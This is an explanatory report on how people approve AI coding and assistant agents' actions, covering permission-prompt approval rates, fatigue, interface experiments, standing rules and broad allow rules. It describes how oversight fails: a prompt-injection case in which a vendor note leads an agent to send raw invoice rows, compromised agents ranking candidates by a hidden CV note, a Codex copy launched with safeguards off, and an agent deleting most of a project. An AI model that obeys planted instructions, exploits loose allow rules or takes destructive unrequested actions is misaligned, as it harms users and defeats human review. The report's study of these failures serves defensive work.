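Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand relies on people recognising a harmful action when a prompt shows it to them. Critics usually point out that people rarely refuse. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure had risen to 97%. Giri and Raina found a rate of 97.1% for Kiro.

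These figures are weaker evidence than they seem for approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts, though people often cite them as proof of it.

### What an approval rate can show

A careful reader approves nearly everything too, because most requests are harmless. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that one call in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful calls approves 99.9% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users do. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmless requests that a person refuses anyway, and d the catch rate, then:

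approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − r) + p × (1 − d)

If two people each reject 3% of harmless requests, and one catches every harmful call while the other catches only 13.6% of them, the first approves 96.90% of all requests and the second approves 96.99%. A vendor could not tell the two apart by their approval rates.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing, or the people who refused most often may have moved to auto mode, which was then an optional preview.

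Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. As evidence, it points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, which shows they are willing to refuse, but only 3% of its requests for single actions.

The comparison is only weak evidence that people review single actions less carefully, because a plan covers many actions. If each action has a 3% chance of being one the user would refuse, a plan with 16 of them has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of containing at least one. Someone who examined plans and single actions equally closely could therefore produce both figures. Refusing a plan also loses little, since the agent hasn't started work.

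Plans are easier to judge as well, because they describe the work in ordinary language. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the changes to a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had faced a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Low refusal rates could thus mean that people don't read the prompts or that the prompts contain too little information to be useful. To measure attention, researchers have to show people a request already known to be harmful.

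### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic did this in a study it published in August 2026, in the article that announced auto mode as the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With a sample of this size, chance would shift the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

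Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests that a person who clicks through the same bare prompts would add little as a backup for the reviewing model. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the model missed were apparently harder for people too. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the model stopped alone. Someone with information the model lacks, such as whose job "abc123" is, might add much more, but the study didn't test that.

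The best evidence for approval fatigue is that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had answered at least 50 prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. If the swap came at different points for different people, the late group could have included more fast clickers from the start.

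Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands while they were still fresh, and about 12 more later. Showing fewer prompts could prevent those 12 approvals but not the other 83, unless the testers had already formed a habit of clicking through prompts in their own work.

#### How far the result carries over

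The testers weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command wiped the test environment. A developer with unsaved work in the folder has more reason to check the command. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 13.6%.

Other features of the study, however, would make a dangerous command easier to catch than in ordinary work. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The dangerous command replaced a routine one, so it probably had little to do with the task and should have stood out, whereas real overreach usually looks like a reasonable next step. The testers also answered prompts for only a single session, while a working developer does so for months.

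Anthropic was testing its own product and chose the commands. The article doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. A reviewing model also handles clearly dangerous commands best. Auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, and nobody has measured how well people would handle those.

Still, these doubts can't explain the whole gap. Even if a personal stake tripled the testers' catch rate, they would stop about 41% of the commands, less than half as many as auto mode did. The result is good evidence that people who are shown a bare command in the middle of other work usually approve it, even when it is plainly dangerous, but poor evidence about people who see better prompts or who sit down specifically to review.

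### Prompts that show how the agent got there

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better prompts on 80 volunteers whose only job was to review. They assigned 20 volunteers to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer answered 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six in breach of the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total.

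Their main example resembles the bookkeeper's problem. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is harmful only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, so a prompt that describes only the request can't reveal the problem.

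The four interfaces gave reviewers increasing help with this.

| Interface | What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact call, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
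| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows, just above the buttons, a statement that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass the file to the auditor. It highlights the recorded steps behind that statement, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

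Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half, or 30.8 percentage points, between the conventional prompt and the ledger. Of that drop, 22.5 points came with the facts that the exact call and the log added. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger, which organises those facts, reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but their 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero.

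The ledger also did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where it might have helped most. They approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. The ledger had a clearer advantage in speed, as reviewers decided about five seconds sooner with it than with the log.

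Reviewers took at least twice as long with either of the fuller interfaces as with the conventional prompt, and found them more demanding. At $60 an hour, the ledger's extra 17 seconds cost about $0.28 per request. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the higher catch rate justifies that cost when a harmful call would lose more than about $900. Reviewers with the ledger also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%. If each of those refusals costs a dollar, the threshold rises to about $1,100. The ledger is therefore sensible for requests involving payments or client data, but wasteful for test runs.

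These sums use the measured catch rates, which are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in practice. Half of the requests were harmful, so reviewers soon had reason to be suspicious. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The experiment also gave reviewers correct summaries, but in practice software has to trace where each file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80 with complete records and 51 of 80 with partial ones. A reviewer who trusts a summary that omits the raw rows may be worse off than one who has no summary, and the researchers suggest testing this.

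### How developers say they read prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the developers who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). One interviewee found reading and approving each request exhausting, and another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

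Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it requires people to notice that a request is unusual before they have read it properly, and a command like `python3 setup.py` doesn't look unusual.

Nearly half of developers report reading commands carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous ones. People probably both read less carefully than they report and sometimes fail to recognise the danger in a command they have read. A third of people admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

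A larger survey suggests that developers who review code carefully aren't much more careful about approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who check every line of code may see the permission prompt as an obstacle to getting that code. That is a mistake when a command deletes data or exposes a password, because the finished code may show no trace of it.

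Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The more plausible explanations are that people who approve quickly see more go wrong, or that those who let agents do riskier work both hear more stories and face more prompts. Hearing about an accident is unlikely to make people careless.

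Developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved without scrutiny four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This fits the experiment on better prompts, since a diff gives the reader something concrete to check. But this is a correlation, and developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful.

### Feeling careful and being careful

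People who miss a problem often feel sure that they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers check code written by an agent. Reviewing code differs from answering permission prompts and gives the reviewer far more time. Each programmer completed six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers had been warned in the instructions that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code.

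The participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Users' sense of having checked properly is therefore a poor guide to whether they have, and they will mostly answer yes when an interface asks "are you sure?"

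A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one in which the tests had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven cases are too few to measure how fast alertness fades, though the pattern fits what developers report about familiar prompts.

Warnings helped people notice that an agent had been compromised, but most still missed it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. One agent, for example, ranked job candidates according to a hidden note in a CV. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something odd. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped the work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%.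 These rates overstate how many people noticed, because they include participants who were unsure whether they had.

The alert worked far better when people could easily check what it was about. In a cover-letter task, it raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40%. In an email task, where checking meant reading the messages in detail, the share rose from 9.3% to only 15%. The bookkeeper's prompt should therefore display the attachment so that she doesn't have to go and look for it.

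Li and colleagues also found that many participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Permission prompts may have a similar effect. A user who has answered 40 of them may feel that the session is under control, even if they didn't read them.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

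Yan (2026) found the highest catch rate for an ordinary prompt in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

| Test | What participants were doing | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | Coding | One per session, under 2% | About 5% |
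| Anthropic, early in the session | Coding | One per session | About 17% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Reviewing requests | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, per-action approval | Supervising a simulated day | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consent ledger | Reviewing requests | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The number of prompts explains some of the spread in catch rates. Nobody in the two smaller experiments answered more than 18 requests after practice, so fatigue had little time to build up. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of harmful actions, while reviewers with a conventional prompt caught 45.0%. Something else must account for most of that difference.

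One likely cause is what people thought their job was. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues had nothing to do except approve or deny. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. Participants in the study of compromised agents described the same thing, and one said he missed the warnings because he was concentrating on solving the problem. In daily use, a permission prompt nearly always interrupts another task, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in this respect.

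The catch rate also depends on how a study defines harm. Anthropic's commands were dangerous in themselves, whereas Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as harmful. His participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight 88.2% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. Many of them probably noticed that the call was extra and were happy to have it, so a low catch rate for such actions may reflect what people want rather than inattention.

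Changing the information on the screen raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 75.8% with everything else held constant. The effect of stakes is unknown, because none of these experiments put the participants' own money, files or reputation at risk. Surveys give conflicting hints. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. But in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

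### What older research says about warnings

Earlier research on web browsers is more encouraging, and it covers people with something to lose. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, the shares were a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Users heeded most of the warnings in three of these four groups, which contradicted the common belief that everyone ignores them.

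Google raised the share of people who heeded Chrome's warning about insecure connections from 37% to 62% by redesigning the warning to steer them towards the safe choice.

A browser shows a malware warning only after it has found a specific sign of danger, and the warning recommends going back. An agent's harness usually shows a permission prompt because no rule covers the call, so the prompt itself isn't evidence that anything is wrong. Users who approve these prompts without reading them will nearly always be right, and they learn this from each harmless request. They would be wrong much more often if they ignored malware warnings in the same way.

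Agent software can move closer to the browser's approach by prompting only when something looks wrong. Kiro's reviewing model already refers only unclear actions to the user. Giri and Raina say that after repeated blocks, Kiro includes the reason in the prompt. People should take such prompts more seriously, though the sharp drop in prompts could leave them out of practice.

### When harmful requests are rare

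Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, and separate research on visual search suggests that rarity alone makes people miss things. In visual search, someone looks for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. It differs from fatigue because well-rested people can show it too.

When untrained people search for targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, they can miss 40% or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and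 in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. In real baggage checks and cancer screening, well below 1% of cases contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

There are at least two explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who keep finding nothing get into the habit of answering "nothing there" quickly, sometimes before they have seen the target. They also stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Both explanations seem to fit a developer answering the fortieth confirmation prompt of an afternoon.

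Reading a command isn't the same as scanning an image, so the numbers don't transfer directly. If misses rose fourfold, reviewers with the consent ledger would approve 97% of harmful requests instead of 24.2%, and reviewers with the conventional prompt would approve 220%, which is impossible. But people probably do miss more harmful requests when those requests are rare, so experiments in which a third or half of the requests are harmful overstate how well people would do at work.

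The bookkeeper's rules cut her prompts from 100 a week to ten. If nearly all the risk lies in those ten, the share of harmful requests among them rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. She is less tired and has more reason to check each one. But people in the simulated baggage check missed four times as many targets when targets appeared at that same rate of one in 100, so she would still approve some harmful messages if she relied on vigilance alone.

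Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven, including forced delays and having people search in pairs. The only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. An agent could do the same by occasionally showing a run of fake dangerous prompts and giving feedback after each answer, but users would probably start refusing more harmless requests.

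A vendor could also scatter single fake prompts through normal sessions, much as Anthropic did to measure its testers. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image. The closest equivalent to a second screener in agent software is a reviewing model that checks the call as well as a person. Anthropic's testers added only six catches to the model's 937, so the person in such a pair needs to see more than the command itself.

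## What people do when they can approve in advance

People answer confirmation prompts in the middle of other work, which is one reason they miss harmful requests. Yan tested whether setting rules beforehand would help people who don't work in software. The group that wrote its own rules let through more overreach than the group that approved every action. Most of the rules required the assistant to ask for approval, which people usually gave.

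### One simulated day under three designs

In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults through a testing service and kept 113 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, supervising a scripted assistant through a day of email and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which its tasks required, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, it overreached by trying to call the airport to confirm a flight, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

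In one group, people approved or denied every action. In another, a reviewing model had screened the actions beforehand. It allowed eight to run and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, it never blocked anything, so people still decided every case of overreach.

People in the remaining group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the required actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

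| | Per-action approval | Model review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. The gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups, so no group blocked more overreach simply by refusing everything.

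Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% without reliably saving time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. By subtraction, writing the rules took about 31 seconds, and people then spent about nine seconds on each prompt instead of eight. Someone who kept the same rules for a month would write them only once, and so could save time.

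### Why "ask" gave so little protection

The 35 people in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules, choosing "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for three of the four kinds of action. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. The "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 required actions. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked no required actions, because both actions in that category were overreach. People couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" there too.

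People with clear views often hesitated to turn them into rules. Before the day began, Yan asked everyone about two examples of each kind of action. In 22 cases, someone in the standing-rules group answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both. In 11 of those cases the person set the matching rule, and in ten they chose "ask".

An "ask" rule protects people well if they refuse the requests they don't want. In this group, the assistant attempted 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 to a person. People explicitly approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

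These approvals account for the whole gap between the standing-rules group and the per-action group. People with standing rules approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were prompted about. At the per-action group's approval rate of 40.3%, they would have approved about 80. Adding the 15 that ran under "allow" rules would bring the total to 95 out of 245, a catch rate of about 61%, slightly better than the 59.6% for per-action approval. The rules themselves therefore did no net harm, but people who had them approved more of the same requests.

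Yan's data can't show why. People who had just told the assistant to ask may have relaxed because they took each prompt as a sign that their rule was working, much as participants in the study by Li and colleagues trusted an agent more after seeing warnings. People with standing rules also saw fewer routine requests, which may have made a lounge pass stand out less. That can't be the main reason, though, because the model-review group saw even fewer routine requests and approved only 46.1% of overreach.

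People in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so a vendor that only asked its users how they felt would not notice the difference in protection. Yan suggests an interface should show people, before they choose "ask", which actions would need their approval and roughly how often.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Yan paid for this experiment independently, whereas most of the evidence on prompts comes from companies that sell agents. The most awkward of its several weaknesses is the recruitment. Yan's software at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but the standing-rules group ended up with only 16 usable participants, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. These late recruits didn't create the result, because without them the gap to per-action approval is larger, at 25.0 points, with a wider interval of 9.8 to 40.2.

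The small size of the original group is a more serious concern. It had 16 people, while the other two had 34 and 44. If the software was meant to split people evenly, chance would rarely produce such a large difference. More people may have given up on the version with extra screens for writing rules, and those who stayed may have been more patient or agreeable than those in the other groups.

Approval rates at the prompt are also hard to compare, because people with an "allow" or "never" rule got no prompt for the actions it covered. The ten people who chose "never" for private information would presumably have refused those requests, so leaving them out raises the approval rate. This can't explain the spending results, where 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" and 19 of those 31 approved the insurance. Even if the four who didn't choose "ask" had all refused it, the approval rate would have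 been 54%, compared with 35% under per-action approval. The 20.1-point gap is unaffected, since it counts every overreaching action whether or not a prompt appeared.

Everyone faced the same 18 scripted actions, with none of their own money or messages at risk. The rules were also very coarse. Someone who could have written "pay for transport up to €50, but nothing optional" might have committed to more rules. Yan tested complete designs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of having only four broad ones.

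Yan also categorized each action by hand, whereas a real product would need software to do it. Yan separately tested a program in which a model reads each tool's name and description and assigns the category, comparing its answers with human labels for 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. The program's errors would weaken protection even for people willing to write a "never" rule. In a simulation of such a rule, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and blocked 4% of the tools it shouldn't have. When the program sent uncertain cases to the user, the share that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

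### What developers put in their allow rules

Yan's participants rarely gave up the right to decide later, but many developers give it up readily and in very broad terms. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive, such as one that allows every Python command.

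Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether those two percentages are shares of all active users or only of people with a shell rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote an extremely broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users wrote one that broad, which is still a large enough share to matter.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is a weak measure of risk because it combines users who waived the prompt for `npm test` with users who switched off nearly every prompt. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative because allow rules have no effect in that mode.

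In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published a more detailed analysis of what the rules contain, based on 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories.

| What the file allows or contains | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Any use of `rm`, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| Any use of `curl`, which sends and fetches data online | 21.3% |
| Any `git push` | 19.7% |
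| Any Python command | 14.5% |
| Any command for Node.js, which runs JavaScript | 14.4% |
| At least one deny rule | 1.1% |

These files aren't a random sample, because developers normally keep such settings out of shared repositories, and those who don't may be less careful in other ways. Some may also keep their deny rules in another settings file, which would make the 1.1% too low. Still, a fifth of these files waive the prompt for `git push`, the command that defenders of narrow rules most often say should require one.

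Part of this breadth comes from how people create the rules. When Claude Code prompts for approval to run `npm test`, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". According to Anthropic, choosing it saves an allow rule in a settings file that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. An approval for editing files ends with the session. A developer who wants to stop a single interruption can therefore create a shell permission that lasts as long as the project.

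UpGuard notes that the rules suggested this way could cover a command with any arguments, such as Python with any script. The settings files don't show who chose the wording, so some of the broad rules may reflect the product's suggestion more than the developer's judgement. Claude Code now offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow, which helps people who read the prompt but doesn't make the rule narrower.

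Permission rules also accumulate over time. According to the documentation for Apache Magpie, an open-source framework with a tool for auditing permission lists, these lists drift and gather wildcards equivalent to allowing any code to run, and each one is easy to add for some short-lived reason.

### Why a rule for every Python command sets almost no limit

In the rule `python *`, the asterisk stands for any text, so the harness accepts any command that begins with `python`. Because Python is a general-purpose programming language, the rule lets an agent run programs that delete files, read passwords, contact a server or start other programs, with all the rights of the user's account.

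Adding a deny rule for `rm` doesn't fix this, because a Python program can delete files without using `rm`. Only a sandbox restricts what a command can do regardless of how it is written.

Approving `python *` differs from approving `npm test` only in degree, since the tests are code too and the agent may have edited them. But the tests are part of the project, where a colleague can read them later, while a Python command can contain a whole program and leave no file behind.

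Anthropic has auto mode suspend these rules because the mode would be of little use if any command that began with `python` ran before the reviewing model checked it. The settings file does not change, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic advises developers to review high-stakes production changes by hand. But a developer who switches from auto mode to manual approval to do this also reactivates the old Python rule, so the commands it covers run without a prompt or a reviewing model. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete the rule or add an ask rule that overrides it before switching.

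OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`, though they give no figure. In Codex, such a rule lets the commands run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. The team also found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI staff presumably know what Python can do, which suggests that the main cause is impatience with prompts rather than ignorance.

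### Reports of what went wrong

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* contains the best collection of cases in which such choices ended badly. Its 290 public reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages and the rest mainly from social media, product forums and blogs. An agent did confirmed harm in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and the other 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated harm.

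The 80 reports in which users had turned on automatic approval make up 28% of the total. This is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but it doesn't establish that automatic approval is hardly more common among the failures than in ordinary use. The reports cover other products and an earlier period, and nobody knows how many similar accidents went unreported. The 80 cases show that automatic approval contributes to real losses, but not how much it raises the risk.

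Another 52 reports involved filters that checked the text of a shell command but failed to detect what the command did. Some of these filters were meant to block dangerous commands, and others to approve safe ones automatically. The Python rule's weakness is one example of this problem, which affects even people who never turned their prompts off.

A waiver can remain in effect after the task it was meant for. In one case, a Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's decision was sensible for the duplicates, but the setting could not limit deletion to them. A permission that expired with the task would have prevented the loss. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40% of the harm was at least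 partly unrecoverable.

### What changes with experience

People who have used an agent for longer let it do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by their number of past sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

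The rise in interruptions is good evidence that experienced users still pay attention, but weaker evidence that they catch harmful actions. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by answering "no" at a prompt. Without prompts, they can only stop it by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people watched no more closely than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

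Most interruptions also look like attempts to steer Claude. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists. However, a model classified the interruptions, and some of the corrections may have averted damage.

The comparison also covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so users had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the beginning. Manual approval was also the default for new users at the time, so some of the trend may come from users discovering that they could change it.

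Watching works best when the agent's steps are short and the user can reverse them. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in a project under version control, interrupting a few seconds late usually does little harm. But interrupting can't recall an email that has already gone to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface for developers were irreversible, though a model made these classifications too, and it could see only part of each customer's system. If that estimate is roughly right, people could watch nearly everything and still confirm the few actions they can't take back, with about one prompt in every 125 calls.

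### Predicting the next answer

If people won't write rules, software might infer them from earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people 20 questions each about whether an assistant could share particular data with a tool, such as a passport number with a booking service. People could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

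The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, some background, such as age group and attitude to privacy, and recommendations drawn from people who had answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident.

People had agreed to share in 69.3% of the decisions used for the test, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right that often. The researchers' program did slightly worse, at 66.9%, when it had none of a person's earlier decisions, but reached 77.7% with just one to four of them. It does learn something about individuals quickly, but 85.1% is about 16 points above what always answering "share" would achieve without any learning.

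Its mistakes matter more for some data than for others. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused to share them when people would have agreed. Wrongly refusing is the safer error, but users would have to go back to the settings to find out why their booking had failed.

A larger limitation is that Wu and colleagues tested the program only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%, and for more than half they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests for which people were already willing to give a lasting answer. In Yan's experiment, where people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, a predictor of this kind would have had few such answers to predict.

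### Whether past approvals show what someone wants

Predicting from past approvals assumes that people approve what they want and would want it again. There is some support for this. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of participants gave the same kind of answer to every request about entertainment or smart-home data, but only 32% to 44% did for shopping, finance and travel. Everyone answered in a single sitting of about 18 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether they would give the same answers a month later. The researchers expect preferences to change, for instance when someone stops trusting a company.

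People's answers can also be consistently wrong. By design, the study included requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A program trained on those answers would learn the mistake and repeat it without giving the person another chance to notice.

Yan's results are even harder to reconcile with stable preferences. People who had said beforehand that the assistant should "never" take an action later saw a prompt for that same action in 56 cases, and approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking, and the approvals alone don't show which. The design of the system also changed the answers. Under per-action approval, 35% of people approved the travel insurance, compared with 61% under their own "ask" rules, although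 both groups read the same description. An approval therefore depends on the situation as well as on what the person wants.

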